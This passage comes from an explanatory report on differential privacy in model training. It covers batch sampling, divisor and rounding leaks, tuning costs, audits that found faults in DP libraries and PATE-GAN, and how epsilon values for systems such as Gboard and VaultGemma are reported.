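Chua and colleagues proposed truncated Poisson sampling, which still chooses each record independently but gives the hardware batches of a fixed size. The developer sets a maximum batch size slightly above the expected one. The program fills smaller batches with blank examples that don't affect the sum and drops the excess records from larger ones.

Dropping records breaks the independence that the proof relies on, but this happens so rarely that a small addition to delta covers it. If *p* is the probability that a batch exceeds the maximum, then over *T* steps the addition is at most

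$$T\,(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,p .$$

Google used this method for VaultGemma. The expected batch was 517,989 sequences, and the chips had room for 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288. The size of a Poisson-sampled batch has a standard deviation of about 720, so a batch would have to be almost nine standard deviations above average to overflow. If 524,288 was the maximum, the possibility of overflow adds about 10<sup>−12</sup> to delta over all 100,000 steps, or roughly 1 percent of the published delta. According to the *VaultGemma* report, blank examples made up less than 2 percent of each batch, and sampling during training was about as fast as an ordinary data pipeline.

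Truncated Poisson sampling also hardly reduces accuracy. Chua and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on online adverts, using a dataset of about 46 million examples and batches of 1,024 to 262,144. At the same noise level, private models did about as well with truncated Poisson sampling as with shuffling. When the researchers trained the shuffled models with enough noise to bring even the optimistic lower limit on their leakage down to the target epsilon, those models did worse than the Poisson-sampled ones at small epsilons and slightly better at large ones.

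Poisson sampling reduced accuracy in training without noise, probably because many examples never entered a batch, which may explain why ordinary developers have no reason to adopt it. For private training, the main obstacle was engineering, and VaultGemma shows that developers can overcome it even with 13 trillion tokens. A model already trained on shuffled data must be retrained with Poisson sampling to get the Poisson guarantee.

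### Dividing the noisy sum

In the toy training set of 400 records, the computer divided the noisy sum by the expected batch size, 4, because the actual size depends on who is in the data. The expected size also depends on who is in the data. Without record 1, there would be 399 records, the expected batch size would be 3.99, and the noise after division would be about 0.25 percent larger.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference invalidates many published guarantees. The standard proof covers the noisy sum before division. Dividing afterwards can't weaken the guarantee if the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets, but if the divisors differ, the size of the noise after division is evidence of whether the record was there.

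A short calculation shows how strong the evidence is. With *N* records in one dataset and *N* + 1 in the other, the standard deviation of the noise differs by a fraction of about 1/*N*. Suppose the attacker can remove the known gradients from an update to a model with *d* parameters. That leaves *d* independent draws of noise, from which the attacker can estimate the standard deviation with a relative error of about 1/√(2*d*). Dividing the difference by the error gives the μ for one step:

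$$\mu \approx \frac{1/N}{1/\sqrt{2d}} = \frac{\sqrt{2d}}{N}.$$

Over *T* steps, μ grows by a factor of √*T*. The noise multiplier doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more noise doesn't help. Keeping the batch secret doesn't help much either if the model has many more parameters than the dataset has records. The attacker can ignore the directions of all the known records' gradients, and most of the remaining directions contain only noise.

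| Parameters | Records | Steps | Approximate μ from the divisor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,010 | 4 | 1 | about 50 |
| 26,010 | 60,000 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 million | 60,000 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 million | 60,000 | 200 | 0.4 |
| 10 million | 50,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 1 billion | 13 billion | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The effect is very large for tiny datasets and negligible for one as large as VaultGemma's. It can also be serious for an ordinary image model (fifth row), because it has many parameters and trains for thousands of steps.

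Wang and colleagues audited four published methods. DPSUR divides by the actual batch size, while the papers on DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage describe dividing by the expected size. DPSGD-HF, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2021, uses hand-designed image features. For three of the methods, the auditors changed the version of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, so that the code matched the papers. All four methods leaked more than the standard proof allows.

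The audits are weak evidence about real training, because they compared datasets of four and five records over a single step. With four records, the noise differs by 20 percent between the two datasets, and 26,010 parameters are enough to measure the noise to within half a percent. With 60,000 records, the difference is less than 0.002 percent, which is too small to detect in one step. The auditors say that testing larger datasets would have taken too many resources. Their theoretical curves do suggest a weaker guarantee for some models trained on 60,000 images, but those curves apply to an attacker who also learns which records were in each batch.

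When training divides by the actual batch size, one extra record changes the divisor by a larger fraction, but only in the steps where the record enters the batch, and the batch size varies at random anyway. The limit that Wang and colleagues calculated for DPSUR on 60,000 images stayed close to the standard guarantee.

### The rounding rule in Opacus

Recent versions of Opacus divide by the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number. For most dataset sizes, one extra record doesn't change the rounded number, so the problem disappears. But if the extra record raises the rounded number by one, the divisor changes by a fraction of 1/(batch size), which is much larger than 1/(dataset size).

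Wang and colleagues give an example with a sampling probability of 0.005. A dataset of 140,199 records has an expected batch size of 700.995, which Opacus rounds down to 700, while a dataset of 140,200 records has an expected batch size of exactly 701. For a model with 26,010 parameters trained for 200 steps, replacing *N* with 700 in the approximation above gives a μ of about 4.6. This problem affects only about one dataset size in 200, but DP has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

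An earlier audit had already found a problem with this rule on small datasets. According to Wang and colleagues, the library's accountant computed an epsilon of about 1.2, but the audit measured about 2.5. The audit found no gap on large datasets, as one would expect unless it tested a size where the rounding changes.

All these cases leak the exact size of the dataset. The size identifies a person only if the attacker already knows that the dataset has either *N* or *N* + 1 records and that this person is the difference, as in the sickle cell example, where subtracting two exact counts revealed one man's status. Many developers publish the size of their dataset anyway. The zero-out or replace-one definition then fits better, and under either one the expected batch size is the same for both neighbouring datasets. VaultGemma's guarantee uses the zero-out definition, so dividing by the expected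 batch size doesn't affect it.

A developer who wants to keep the dataset's size secret can choose a fixed divisor before looking at the data. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because changing the learning rate has the same effect as changing the divisor. The learning rate and the sampling probability must also be fixed in advance, since calculating either from the dataset's size could reveal that size again. The error that Wang and colleagues found in add-or-remove guarantees for such code is real, but it is easy to fix and reveals only the number of records.

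### Tuning on the private data

Before the final run, developers normally try several learning rates, clipping norms and batch sizes, and keep the settings that work best. Each trial on private data uses that data again, but a published epsilon may cover only the last run. For VaultGemma, Google trained seven models with different learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level it studied. The *VaultGemma* report doesn't mention these trials in its privacy accounting or specify which data they used. One sequence among 13 billion is very unlikely to change the best learning rate, but if the trials used the same data as the final run, the epsilon of 2 doesn't formally cover them.

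*Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2022) showed that settings chosen through non-private trials can reveal private information. If one unusual record changes which setting works best, the chosen setting is evidence that the record was present. Even if each trial is private, picking the best of several results can reveal more than any one of them.

In the coin-flipping survey, for example, a respondent might go through the procedure ten times and report "yes" if any answer was yes. Someone whose true answer is no would then report "no" with probability (3/4)<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 percent, compared with (1/4)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million, for someone whose true answer is yes. A "no" is therefore 59,049 times as likely from the first person, so epsilon rises from 1.1 to 11, the same as if the respondent had published all ten answers.

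Keeping the number of trials random and secret prevents most of this increase. If the respondent stops after each trial with probability 1/10, the average is still ten trials, but a final "no" may just mean that there were very few trials. A final "no" is now only about 7 times as likely from someone whose true answer is no as from someone whose true answer is yes, which gives an epsilon of about 2. Liu and Talwar proved in 2019 that with this stopping rule and a delta of zero, the epsilon for choosing the best result is at most three times that of one trial. Papernot and Steinke extended the approach to the Rényi accounting used for DP-SGD and found that the extra leakage is modest if every trial is private.

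Developers can also count every trial toward the total privacy loss. If ten runs each add simple Gaussian noise and have an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001, their combined μ is about 5.3. That corresponds to an epsilon of about 36 at the same delta, which is less than the 80 from simple addition but still too large to mean much. If developers compare the models using a separate set of private records, those records need protection too.

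These figures are worst cases, and the risk depends on the secret. The released model is one of the candidates, so an attacker's chance of recovering a secret from it is at most the sum of the chances for all the candidates. For a random nine-digit number and a μ of 1.57, choosing among 100 private models raises the upper limit on that chance from 0.0005 percent to 0.05 percent. The limit is almost no use for a yes-or-no secret, because it is already close to 100 percent for a single model.

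The simplest fix is to tune on public data that resembles the private data, or to reuse settings from an earlier project. Neither option uses the private records, but the resulting settings may suit those records less well. A developer with unusual data, such as rare medical scans, may have to tune on the private records and accept a larger epsilon.

### Noise on a computer that rounds

The proof treats noise as a real number with unlimited digits, but a computer stores only a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds noise to a count that is 0 without a certain person and 1 with them. If the count is 0 and the noise is 0.0123, the machine outputs 0.0123. If the count is 1, the same output would need noise of −0.9877, which the machine can't produce because it has four significant digits. The nearest outputs it can reach are 0.012 and 0.013.

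An attacker who sees 0.0123 therefore knows that the person is absent. The ratio of probabilities is infinite, so no epsilon covers this output, and delta has to cover it instead. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, about 35 percent of the outputs from a count of 0 would reveal the person's absence this way, most of them between −1 and 0. Real computers keep many more digits, but the problem remains because stored numbers are always more closely spaced near zero than further away.

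Mironov (2012) discovered this weakness and found that all four general-purpose DP systems then publicly available, which used Laplace noise, were vulnerable (*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy*). Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2022) later showed that similar attacks work on Gaussian noise, including in models trained with a private form of gradient descent (*Are We There Yet?*).

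To carry out such an attack on DP-SGD, the attacker would have to know the other records' gradients and the noisy result down to the last stored digit. Someone who has only the finished model sees the sum of thousands of steps, rounded after each one. This should make the attack much harder, but the proof does not establish that it does.

The program can fix this by rounding the sum to a fixed grid and drawing the noise from the same grid. If the machine in the example used only multiples of 0.01, it could reach the same outputs from a count of 0 as from a count of 1. A fine enough grid has almost no effect on accuracy. The program must also avoid revealing the noise in other ways. For example, Jin and colleagues found that some methods for drawing noise from a grid take longer when the noise is larger, so an attacker who can time the program learns something about the noise.

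Most programs also don't use truly random numbers. They calculate a long sequence from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who works out the seed can recreate the noise and subtract it. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A cryptographically secure generator with a long, secret seed prevents this in practice, but the guarantee then holds only against attackers with realistic computing power, while the definition of differential privacy also covers attackers with unlimited computing power.

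*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding and insecure random numbers among the known ways DP software fails, but reports that most violations come from elsewhere in the program, such as noise on the wrong scale or a mistaken limit on one record's influence. A developer with limited time should therefore check those parts of the code first.

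## Which claimed guarantees were broken by coding errors?

Coding errors have broken guarantees in research code and in widely used libraries. In the clearest case, the claimed epsilon for a training method was 0.21, but an audit showed that the true value was above 2.79. A 2026 audit of 12 open-source libraries found faults in seven that can weaken the guarantee. All six public versions of PATE-GAN, a popular generator of synthetic data, leaked more than their claimed epsilon of 1 allows. Many of the faults were small mistakes in the code around the noise-adding step, such as a wrong variable name.

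### The claim of 0.21

The public code for Backpropagation Clipping, a 2022 variant of DP-SGD, reached 98.9 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, at a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 0.00001. Abadi and colleagues had reported 97 percent at an epsilon of 8. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited the method in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, partly because it beat the best earlier result by a factor of 30.

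They took an image from MNIST's test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner to make it stand out. They trained 100,000 models on the ordinary training set and another 100,000 on the same set plus this image. The attack flagged a model as trained on the image if its error on the image was below 2.64. It flagged 4,922 of the models that had trained on the image and 174 of those that had not. If the true epsilon were 0.21, an attack with that false positive rate could have correctly flagged at most about 216 models on average.

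After a very wide allowance for chance, the detection rate was still at least 4.49 percent and the false positive rate at most 0.27 percent. These rates imply an epsilon above 2.79, with 99.9999999 percent confidence. The auditors had chosen the image and the threshold using other models, which they then discarded, so the result avoids the shortcut of tuning and testing on the same models, which weakens many audits. They note that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claimed epsilon of 0.21 with 99 percent confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one GPU.

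### Dividing before clipping

The fault was in the order of two operations. Backpropagation Clipping works layer by layer. It limits the length of each example's input to a layer and the length of the error signal that comes back to that layer. The product of the two limits, here 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.01, is the most that one example's gradient for the layer can measure. If *C* is this product, *B* is the batch size and *g*<sub>i</sub> is one example's gradient, the noise was right for the first of these calculations, but the code performed the second:

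$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C(g_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{g_i}{B}\right).$$

The standard loss function averages over the batch, so the code divided each example's gradient by the batch size *B*, which was 4,096, before clipping it to a maximum length of 0.01. It should have clipped first. A gradient of length 1 would then have shrunk to 0.01 and contributed 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024. Instead, the division reduced it to about 0.00024, which was already below the limit, so clipping had no effect and the example contributed 100 times as much as the noise could properly hide. A gradient of length 41 or more would contribute the full 0.01, which is 4,096 times too much.

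If we treat the claimed guarantee as simple Gaussian noise, its μ is about 0.06. Noise that is 4,096 times too small raises μ to about 260 in the worst case, far above the value of 6 at which almost no privacy remains. The audit's figure of 2.79 is only a lower limit, obtained from one image with a simple attack on finished models.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require running an attack. If one example can change the batch gradient by at most *s*, then *B* examples together can't make it longer than *Bs*. The code failed this check, and Tramèr and colleagues also knew of similar mistakes in two other programs. The method's developers accepted the finding and set out to increase the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Much of the method's apparent advantage had therefore come from adding too little noise.

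Later audits of this kind of fault gave different results depending on the method used. In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) ran DP-SGD with the division before the clipping and gave the attacker every noisy gradient. Their one-run audit detected the violation at every claimed epsilon they tried, while the older one-run audit by Steinke and colleagues detected it only when the claimed epsilon was small. A 2023 test examined a closely related fault, in which the program clipped the average of the whole batch. The claimed epsilon for one step was 1.27, but an audit using the Gaussian trade-off curve showed the true value was above 35. Older methods also detected the violation, but their lower bounds on epsilon were below 10, so a developer might have thought some protection remained.

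### Why a large epsilon hides faults

A lower limit of 2.79 on epsilon disproves a claim of 0.21, but it would not have disproved a claim of 3 or 8, however badly the code had scaled the noise. For the same reason, the weakest audit in the June 2026 comparison failed to detect noise at half the required scale.

Larger epsilons also take more evidence to confirm. With an attack that never makes a mistake, confirming an epsilon of 1 takes only about a dozen models of each kind, but confirming an epsilon of 8 takes thousands.

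A developer who plans to train at an epsilon of 8 can partly avoid this problem by first auditing the same code at a much smaller epsilon. An error in scaling the noise will usually be present at both settings and is easier to detect at the smaller one. This audit won't catch a fault that appears only at the final run's settings.

### Running a program twice with the same random numbers

An audit based on attacks also doesn't show which line of code is wrong. For their 2026 audit, Cebere and colleagues therefore built a tool that inspects the program's internals. The tool relies on sensitivity, the most that one record can change a value before the program adds noise. The programmer declares the sensitivity, and the program scales the noise to match.

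The tool runs the program on one dataset. At each step that adds noise, it records the value before the noise and the result after it. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers. When the second run reaches a noisy step, the tool records the new value but returns the noisy result from the first run. Everything that follows should then be identical in both runs. Any difference means that the program has used private data without adding noise.

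The tool also compares the recorded values. Erb and Fitzsimons, in *Research post*, give the example of a program that counts records, doubles the count and adds noise for a declared sensitivity of 1. Adding a fourth record raises the value before noise from 6 to 8, a change of 2, so the program adds half the noise it needs. Two runs are enough to find this fault, whereas an attack would need many. If the developer doesn't trust a noisy step itself, the tool can run that step alone thousands of times and estimate how much it leaks.

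### What the audit of 12 libraries found

The table lists the faults that can weaken a guarantee. PrivBayes, AIM and JAM are methods for generating synthetic data.

| Library | Component | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Covariance, used in logistic regression | Limits extreme values, then calculates from the original data anyway |
| Diffprivlib | Linear regression | Uses a column's lower bound twice instead of both bounds |
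| Diffprivlib | Logistic regression | Reads the list of possible classes from the private data |
| Private-PGM | JAM | Declares too small a sensitivity for the scores it uses to choose statistics |
| Synthcity | PrivBayes | Adds no noise at one setting, and makes a decision using an exact private score |
| MOSTLY AI | Synthetic data engine | Counts the privacy cost of one noisy calculation when it runs two, and uses exact data to decide which calculations to run |
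| dpmm | PrivBayes and AIM | Reads the range of each column from the private data unless the user supplies it |
| Opacus | DP-SGD | Calculates the divisor from the private size of the dataset |

The Diffprivlib error in linear regression looks like a copying mistake. The sensitivity should be the square of the bound with the larger absolute value, which is 10,000 for a column that runs from 0 to 100. The code instead compares the lower bound with itself, gets a sensitivity of 0 for this column, and adds no noise to that part of the calculation.

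The paper's abstract gives a total of 13 violations, but its summary table marks only 12 faults. The difference may come from MOSTLY AI's engine, which has one mark in the table although the text describes two separate decisions based on exact data. One of the 12 faults overstates epsilon rather than leaking data. It is in SmartNoise SQL, which answers database queries. Its accountant uses 1/δ where the formula should have the logarithm of 1/δ, so at a delta of 0.00001 the term is 100,000 instead of 11.5. The result is so large that the program falls back on a simpler rule and reports a larger epsilon than necessary. Users therefore get more privacy than reported, but less accuracy than they could have had.

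The tool found no faults in the parts of JAX-Privacy, Google's Differential Privacy library, PipelineDP and OpenDP that it tested. Those tests were narrow, and for Google's library they covered only a clustering method.

The faults also differ greatly in severity. The Synthcity fault can remove all the noise, while the Opacus fault reveals only the size of the dataset. The audit shows that each fault exists, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn from it.

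Cebere and colleagues reported the faults privately and set a 60-day delay before publishing the details. They do not report which faults the maintainers fixed. Erb and Fitzsimons report that several of the libraries have agreed to add the tool's tests to the automatic checks that run whenever the code changes, and that the Opacus fault was still there more than two years after someone first reported it.

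### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN trains a generator to produce artificial records that resemble real ones. Several "teacher" models each train on a separate part of the private data and vote on whether a record looks real or fake. The program adds noise to the votes, and a "student" model learns from the noisy votes. The generator learns only from the student, so it has no direct access to the private records.

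In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited six public versions of PATE-GAN, three of them by members of the original team. They set epsilon to 1 and trained 24,000 models. The attacker saw only the synthetic data. One experiment used an artificial dataset of four identical records plus a target, and the other used real medical records with an unusual patient as the target. In both, the measured epsilon was well above 1 for every version. With this many models, even a perfect attack could have shown an epsilon of no more than about 4.7, so the true values may be higher.

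The auditors counted 19 privacy violations in the code. The main ones were:

| Version | Main faults |
|---|---|
| Original (2019) | No teachers and no accountant; one model sees all the data; the output copies the exact share of each label |
| Updated (2021) | Every teacher trains on the same part of the data; inverted noise scale |
| Synthcity | Every teacher sees all the data; the accountant reports too small an epsilon |
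| Alan Turing Institute | No teachers and no accountant; one model sees all the data |
| Borealis AI | Reads column ranges from the private data; the accountant reports too large an epsilon |
| SmartNoise | The accountant reports too large an epsilon |

The inverted noise scale shows how a coding error can escape testing. The noise should have a scale of 1/λ, where λ (lambda) is a setting, but the updated version uses λ. The two are equal at the default value of 1, so a test at that value would not reveal the error. When the auditors set λ to 0.001, the noise was a million times too small.

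SmartNoise's only listed violation makes the accountant overestimate privacy loss, which should stop training early and reduce the leak. Yet its measured epsilon was also far above 1. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a difference between PATE-GAN and PATE, the method whose privacy analysis PATE-GAN uses. If so, correcting the code would not be enough, because the proof would be wrong.

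As with Backpropagation Clipping, a leak had made the results look better. The original paper reported an AUC of 87.4 for classifiers trained on synthetic data from a credit dataset in which 0.17 percent of records belong to the rarer class. With the original code, the classifiers scored 87.6 when the code copied the exact label shares from the private data, and 50.0, no better than guessing, when it did not.

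The auditors reported the faults in June 2024, with the exact lines of code and possible fixes. By February 2025 the maintainers had fixed none of the faults, although the Synthcity and SmartNoise libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Wrong operators and missing numbers

The original PATE-GAN code made the sensitivity too small because it used Python's XOR operator, `^`, where it needed the power operator, `**`. In Python, `10**5` is 100,000, but `10^5` compares the binary digits of the two numbers and gives 15. Python gave no error because both expressions are valid.

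Computers also have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for missing or undefined results. Every test of whether NaN is larger than another number returns "false", so a program that shrinks a value only if it is larger than the clipping norm will leave NaN unchanged. Adding NaN to a sum turns the whole sum into NaN, even after noise is added, so anyone who sees the output can tell that the record was there. Cebere and colleagues tried NaN and infinite values on ten components from six libraries, and seven components mishandled both. Only Google's library handled them correctly throughout. A program can prevent the problem by removing or replacing such values before clipping.

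### What a failed or passed audit proves

A private model's guarantee is broken only if an attack does better than the claimed epsilon and delta allow, as one did for Backpropagation Clipping, though people often describe any successful attack as a broken guarantee. The developer then has to correct the code or the proof and train again, because the correction alone does not protect the people whose records were used to train a model that is already public.

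An attack can also succeed without violating the claimed guarantee. Audits of correctly scaled noise at an epsilon of 8 have given lower bounds on epsilon of about 7. These audits found no error, but they showed that an epsilon of 8 gives weak protection against an attacker who can insert gradients, and the remedy is to add more noise.

Other attacks, such as prompting VaultGemma to complete passages that appear many times on the web, fall outside the guarantee. Correcting the code would not prevent this attack. The developer would have to remove the repeats or protect a larger unit.

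An audit that finds no violation is harder to interpret. Its confidence level limits how often an audit would wrongly flag correct code, not how often it would miss a fault. A DP guarantee also covers every record and every pair of neighbouring datasets, while an audit tests only a few. Tramèr and colleagues point out that their audit would not have confirmed the privacy claim they tested if their chosen image had failed to expose the fault. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* when they write that if an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured at some level of confidence that it holds.

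Many faster audits replace part of the training program, for example by inserting gradients directly. Annamalai and colleagues warn that such audits may also miss a large class of faults. For instance, an audit that adds its canary gradient to every batch won't detect an error in how the program selects batches.

The record-and-replay tool has similar limits. It tests the code that runs on particular datasets, so it can miss a fault that only unusual data would trigger or that occurs in one run out of 10,000. The developer also has to mark which values should stay the same, and may overlook one.

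### Preventing and catching faults

Cebere and colleagues recommend that, where possible, developers use frameworks such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics instead of writing their own privacy code. These frameworks build programs from approved operations and calculate the sensitivity automatically. Programmers often get even short algorithms wrong. Annamalai and colleagues cite manual reviews of the sparse vector technique, a well-known method for answering a series of questions privately, which found that most versions were not differentially private. But moving an existing system to such a framework can mean rewriting much of it. Popular libraries can also have faults, as Opacus, SmartNoise and Diffprivlib all did. An error in a shared library affects all its users, although one correction can then help them all.

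Libraries should also state which definition of neighbouring datasets their guarantees use. The Opacus fault arises under add-or-remove but not under replace-one. In Private-PGM's JAM, replacing one record can change each of two error measures by 2. The score is the difference between them, so it can change by 4 if they move in opposite directions. The original research code used 4, and someone seems to have introduced the mistake when moving the code into the library. Google's accounting library makes users choose a definition, so they at least have to consider which one applies.

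Automatic tests are well suited to catching mistakes like JAM's, because they run again whenever someone changes the code. Cebere's team audited all 12 libraries in a few days. Tests are easier to write if the program separates the steps that use private data from the rest. An unusually accurate model at a small epsilon is also a good reason to look for an error.

Formal verification proves that a program satisfies DP before it runs. It usually requires a specialised programming language, which few developers use, and is hard to apply to algorithms as complex as DP-SGD. The proofs also tend to assume that basic operations, such as drawing the noise, are implemented correctly.

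None of these methods lets an outsider confirm how a company trained a particular model. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could. The company would publish a proof that it ran a stated algorithm on its data, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. But the proof shows only that the training matched the stated algorithm. The faulty program could not have produced a valid proof if the stated algorithm was the method described in the Backpropagation Clipping paper, but it could have if the stated algorithm was the program itself, even though the noise was up to 4,096 times too small.

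## How should a large epsilon be judged and reported?

A large epsilon means little unless the report also states its unit of privacy, its delta and whom people have to trust. Researchers at Google have proposed treating values up to 1 as strong and values up to 10 as reasonable, but they chose 10 largely because complex models can still learn at that level. Published values for systems in use range from just under 1 to about 20. Critics say the larger values provide DP in name only, while defenders say a weak limit is better than none.

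### Recommended ranges

Ponomareva and colleagues sort guarantees for machine learning into three tiers and advise developers to aim for the strictest one they can manage.

| Epsilon | Guarantee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Strong | The definition itself limits what an attacker can learn |
| Above 1, up to 10 | Reasonable | Many developers already aim for this, and complex models can still be accurate |
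| Above 10 | Weak or none | Any finite value can reduce memorisation and gives developers a figure to improve on |

The tiers assume that the guarantee covers everything a person contributed, or that each person contributed only one example. VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 covers a passage of text, so it doesn't automatically belong in the middle tier. The tiers also assume the add-or-remove or zero-out definition of neighbouring datasets.

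The case for an epsilon of 10 is mostly practical. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a "sweet spot" for accuracy but concede that a factor of 22,000 is not a strong guarantee. They expected better proofs to show that the true protection is greater, because the standard proof assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model. Later audits weakened that argument by measuring leakage close to the proved limit, in some cases without using the intermediate models. The case for the middle tier therefore depends on real attackers being weaker than the definition assumes.

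When epsilon is above 10, Ponomareva and colleagues want other evidence before a developer releases a model, such as an audit or the removal of sensitive data before training. They cite an experiment in which training with an epsilon of 320 made attempts to extract data from a language model 15 times less successful. They also suggest that an epsilon in the middle tier might be acceptable for a model that only answers queries, if the strongest known audit estimates an epsilon ten times lower. But a stronger attack can soon raise that estimate, as happened with audits of finished models between 2023 and 2024.

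The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considers much more than epsilon when evaluating a privacy guarantee. It published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The draft released for comment (NIST, 2023) describes a guarantee as a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit of privacy at the top and correct code, security, access control and data collection further down. Each part can protect people only if the parts below it hold. For example, even an epsilon of 0.1 doesn't help if someone steals the raw records.

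The draft also calls for a standard that would prescribe parameter settings, so that independent bodies could certify systems. Certification matters because a guarantee is hard to explain to non-experts. NIST's news item on the final guidelines still described the lack of standards as a problem, and gave the example of a vendor that promises its software makes re-identification impossible.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The Board mentions DP as one useful technique but does not specify an epsilon value.

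A single epsilon is hardly enough to establish that a model is anonymous, because at the same epsilon a short secret is much easier to recover than a long one. A developer who wants to make that claim would have to work out the chance of recovery for the kinds of data the model was trained on.

### Values in use

Google has published an unusually detailed record for Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 30 Gboard language models have epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69, at a delta of 10<sup>−10</sup>. The unit of privacy is all the data on one device, which amounts to one person's data if each person uses one phone. Google first trained the models on public web text, which the guarantee does not cover.

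Phones take part in training only when they are charging and on Wi-Fi, so Google can't select them independently at random, as Poisson sampling requires. Google instead uses the DP-FTRL algorithm, whose guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling. DP-FTRL adds noise that partly cancels out from one round to the next, and it relies on each phone contributing rarely and at widely spaced times.

The epsilon a developer can reach depends partly on population size. For Portuguese in Brazil, Google reached an epsilon of 0.994 by using more than 12,000 phones in each round and letting each phone contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Spain has fewer users, and epsilon for its Spanish model fell more slowly, from 8.9 in 2022 to 5.37 and then 3.42. The last improvement came entirely from a better version of DP-FTRL.

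The next table compares several of these models with other systems. The μ values for Google's systems, the detection rates and the epsilons marked "about" are calculated as if each guarantee came from simple Gaussian noise.

| System | Unit | Epsilon | Delta | μ | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Portuguese in Brazil | Device | 0.994 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.17 | 1.6% |
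| Gboard, Spanish in Spain, 2022 | Device | 8.9 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1.27 | 15% |
| Gboard, highest value in 2024 | Device | 13.69 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1.9 | 34% |
| Gboard, English, new system, 2026 | Device | about 4.1 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.66 | 5% |
| VaultGemma | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.33 | 2.3% |
| 2020 US census | Person | about 20 | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 2.70 | 65% |

The epsilon of 8.9 for Gboard users in Spain covers everything a person typed that Google used in training, whereas VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 covers a single training sequence. A person whose writing fills hundreds of VaultGemma's sequences could therefore be less well protected than a Gboard user in Spain, despite VaultGemma's lower epsilon.

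Each Gboard figure also covers only one training run. If someone in Spain contributed to all three versions of the Spanish model, their combined epsilon would be about 11 at the same delta, compared with 3.42 for the latest version alone.

The English model in the table comes from a system that lets outsiders check the guarantee (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Phones encrypt their training data and upload it with a list of the programs that may process it. Those programs run on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove which code they are running. A key service, also sealed this way, gives the decryption key only to programs on the list. Google publishes the programs in a log, so anyone can read the code that adds the noise.

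This helps an outsider confirm what a company actually ran, which audits and code tests don't establish. It still requires trust in the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. Google can also load some unpublished settings while the program runs, so a reviewer has to check that the program stays private whatever those settings are.

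The new system also needs less noise. It collects all the uploads before training starts, so it can space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of rounds any phone contributed to fell from eight to three. The old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to give the same guarantee as the new one gave with 5.16.

Daly and colleagues report a "3x smaller privacy budget" than the previous English model had, with no loss in typing speed. They measure the budget with ρ, which fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Because ρ grows with the square of μ, the proportional drop is smaller on other scales. For Gaussian noise, μ fell from 1.13 to 0.66, and epsilon at a delta of 10<sup>−10</sup> fell from about 7.5 to about 4.1. A reader who took "3x" to mean a third of the epsilon would overestimate the improvement.

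Google uses similar technology to study how people use generative AI on their phones (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). One analysis in that system has an epsilon of 1 per user.

Apple's figures are harder to compare. Ponomareva and colleagues list epsilons of 2 to 16 for data that Apple collects from phones and computers, with each epsilon covering one person's data for one day. Under the basic composition rule, a daily epsilon of 16 adds up to 480 over 30 days. Cyffers notes that Apple had advertised a value of 1. But Apple's devices add the noise before they send anything, so its epsilon limits what Apple itself can learn, while Google's figures limit only what someone can learn from the finished model.

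The epsilon reported for the 2020 US census depends on which tables it covers. Ponomareva and colleagues give 12.2 for a set of demonstration data, and the state-level release has an epsilon of 10.6. Gomez and colleagues calculate a μ of 2.70 for the main algorithm, using the budget that the Census Bureau published in August 2022. That is close to 3, which Dong and colleagues call "basically non-private", but their description applies only to an attacker who already knows everyone else's answers.

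### Whether a large epsilon is worth having

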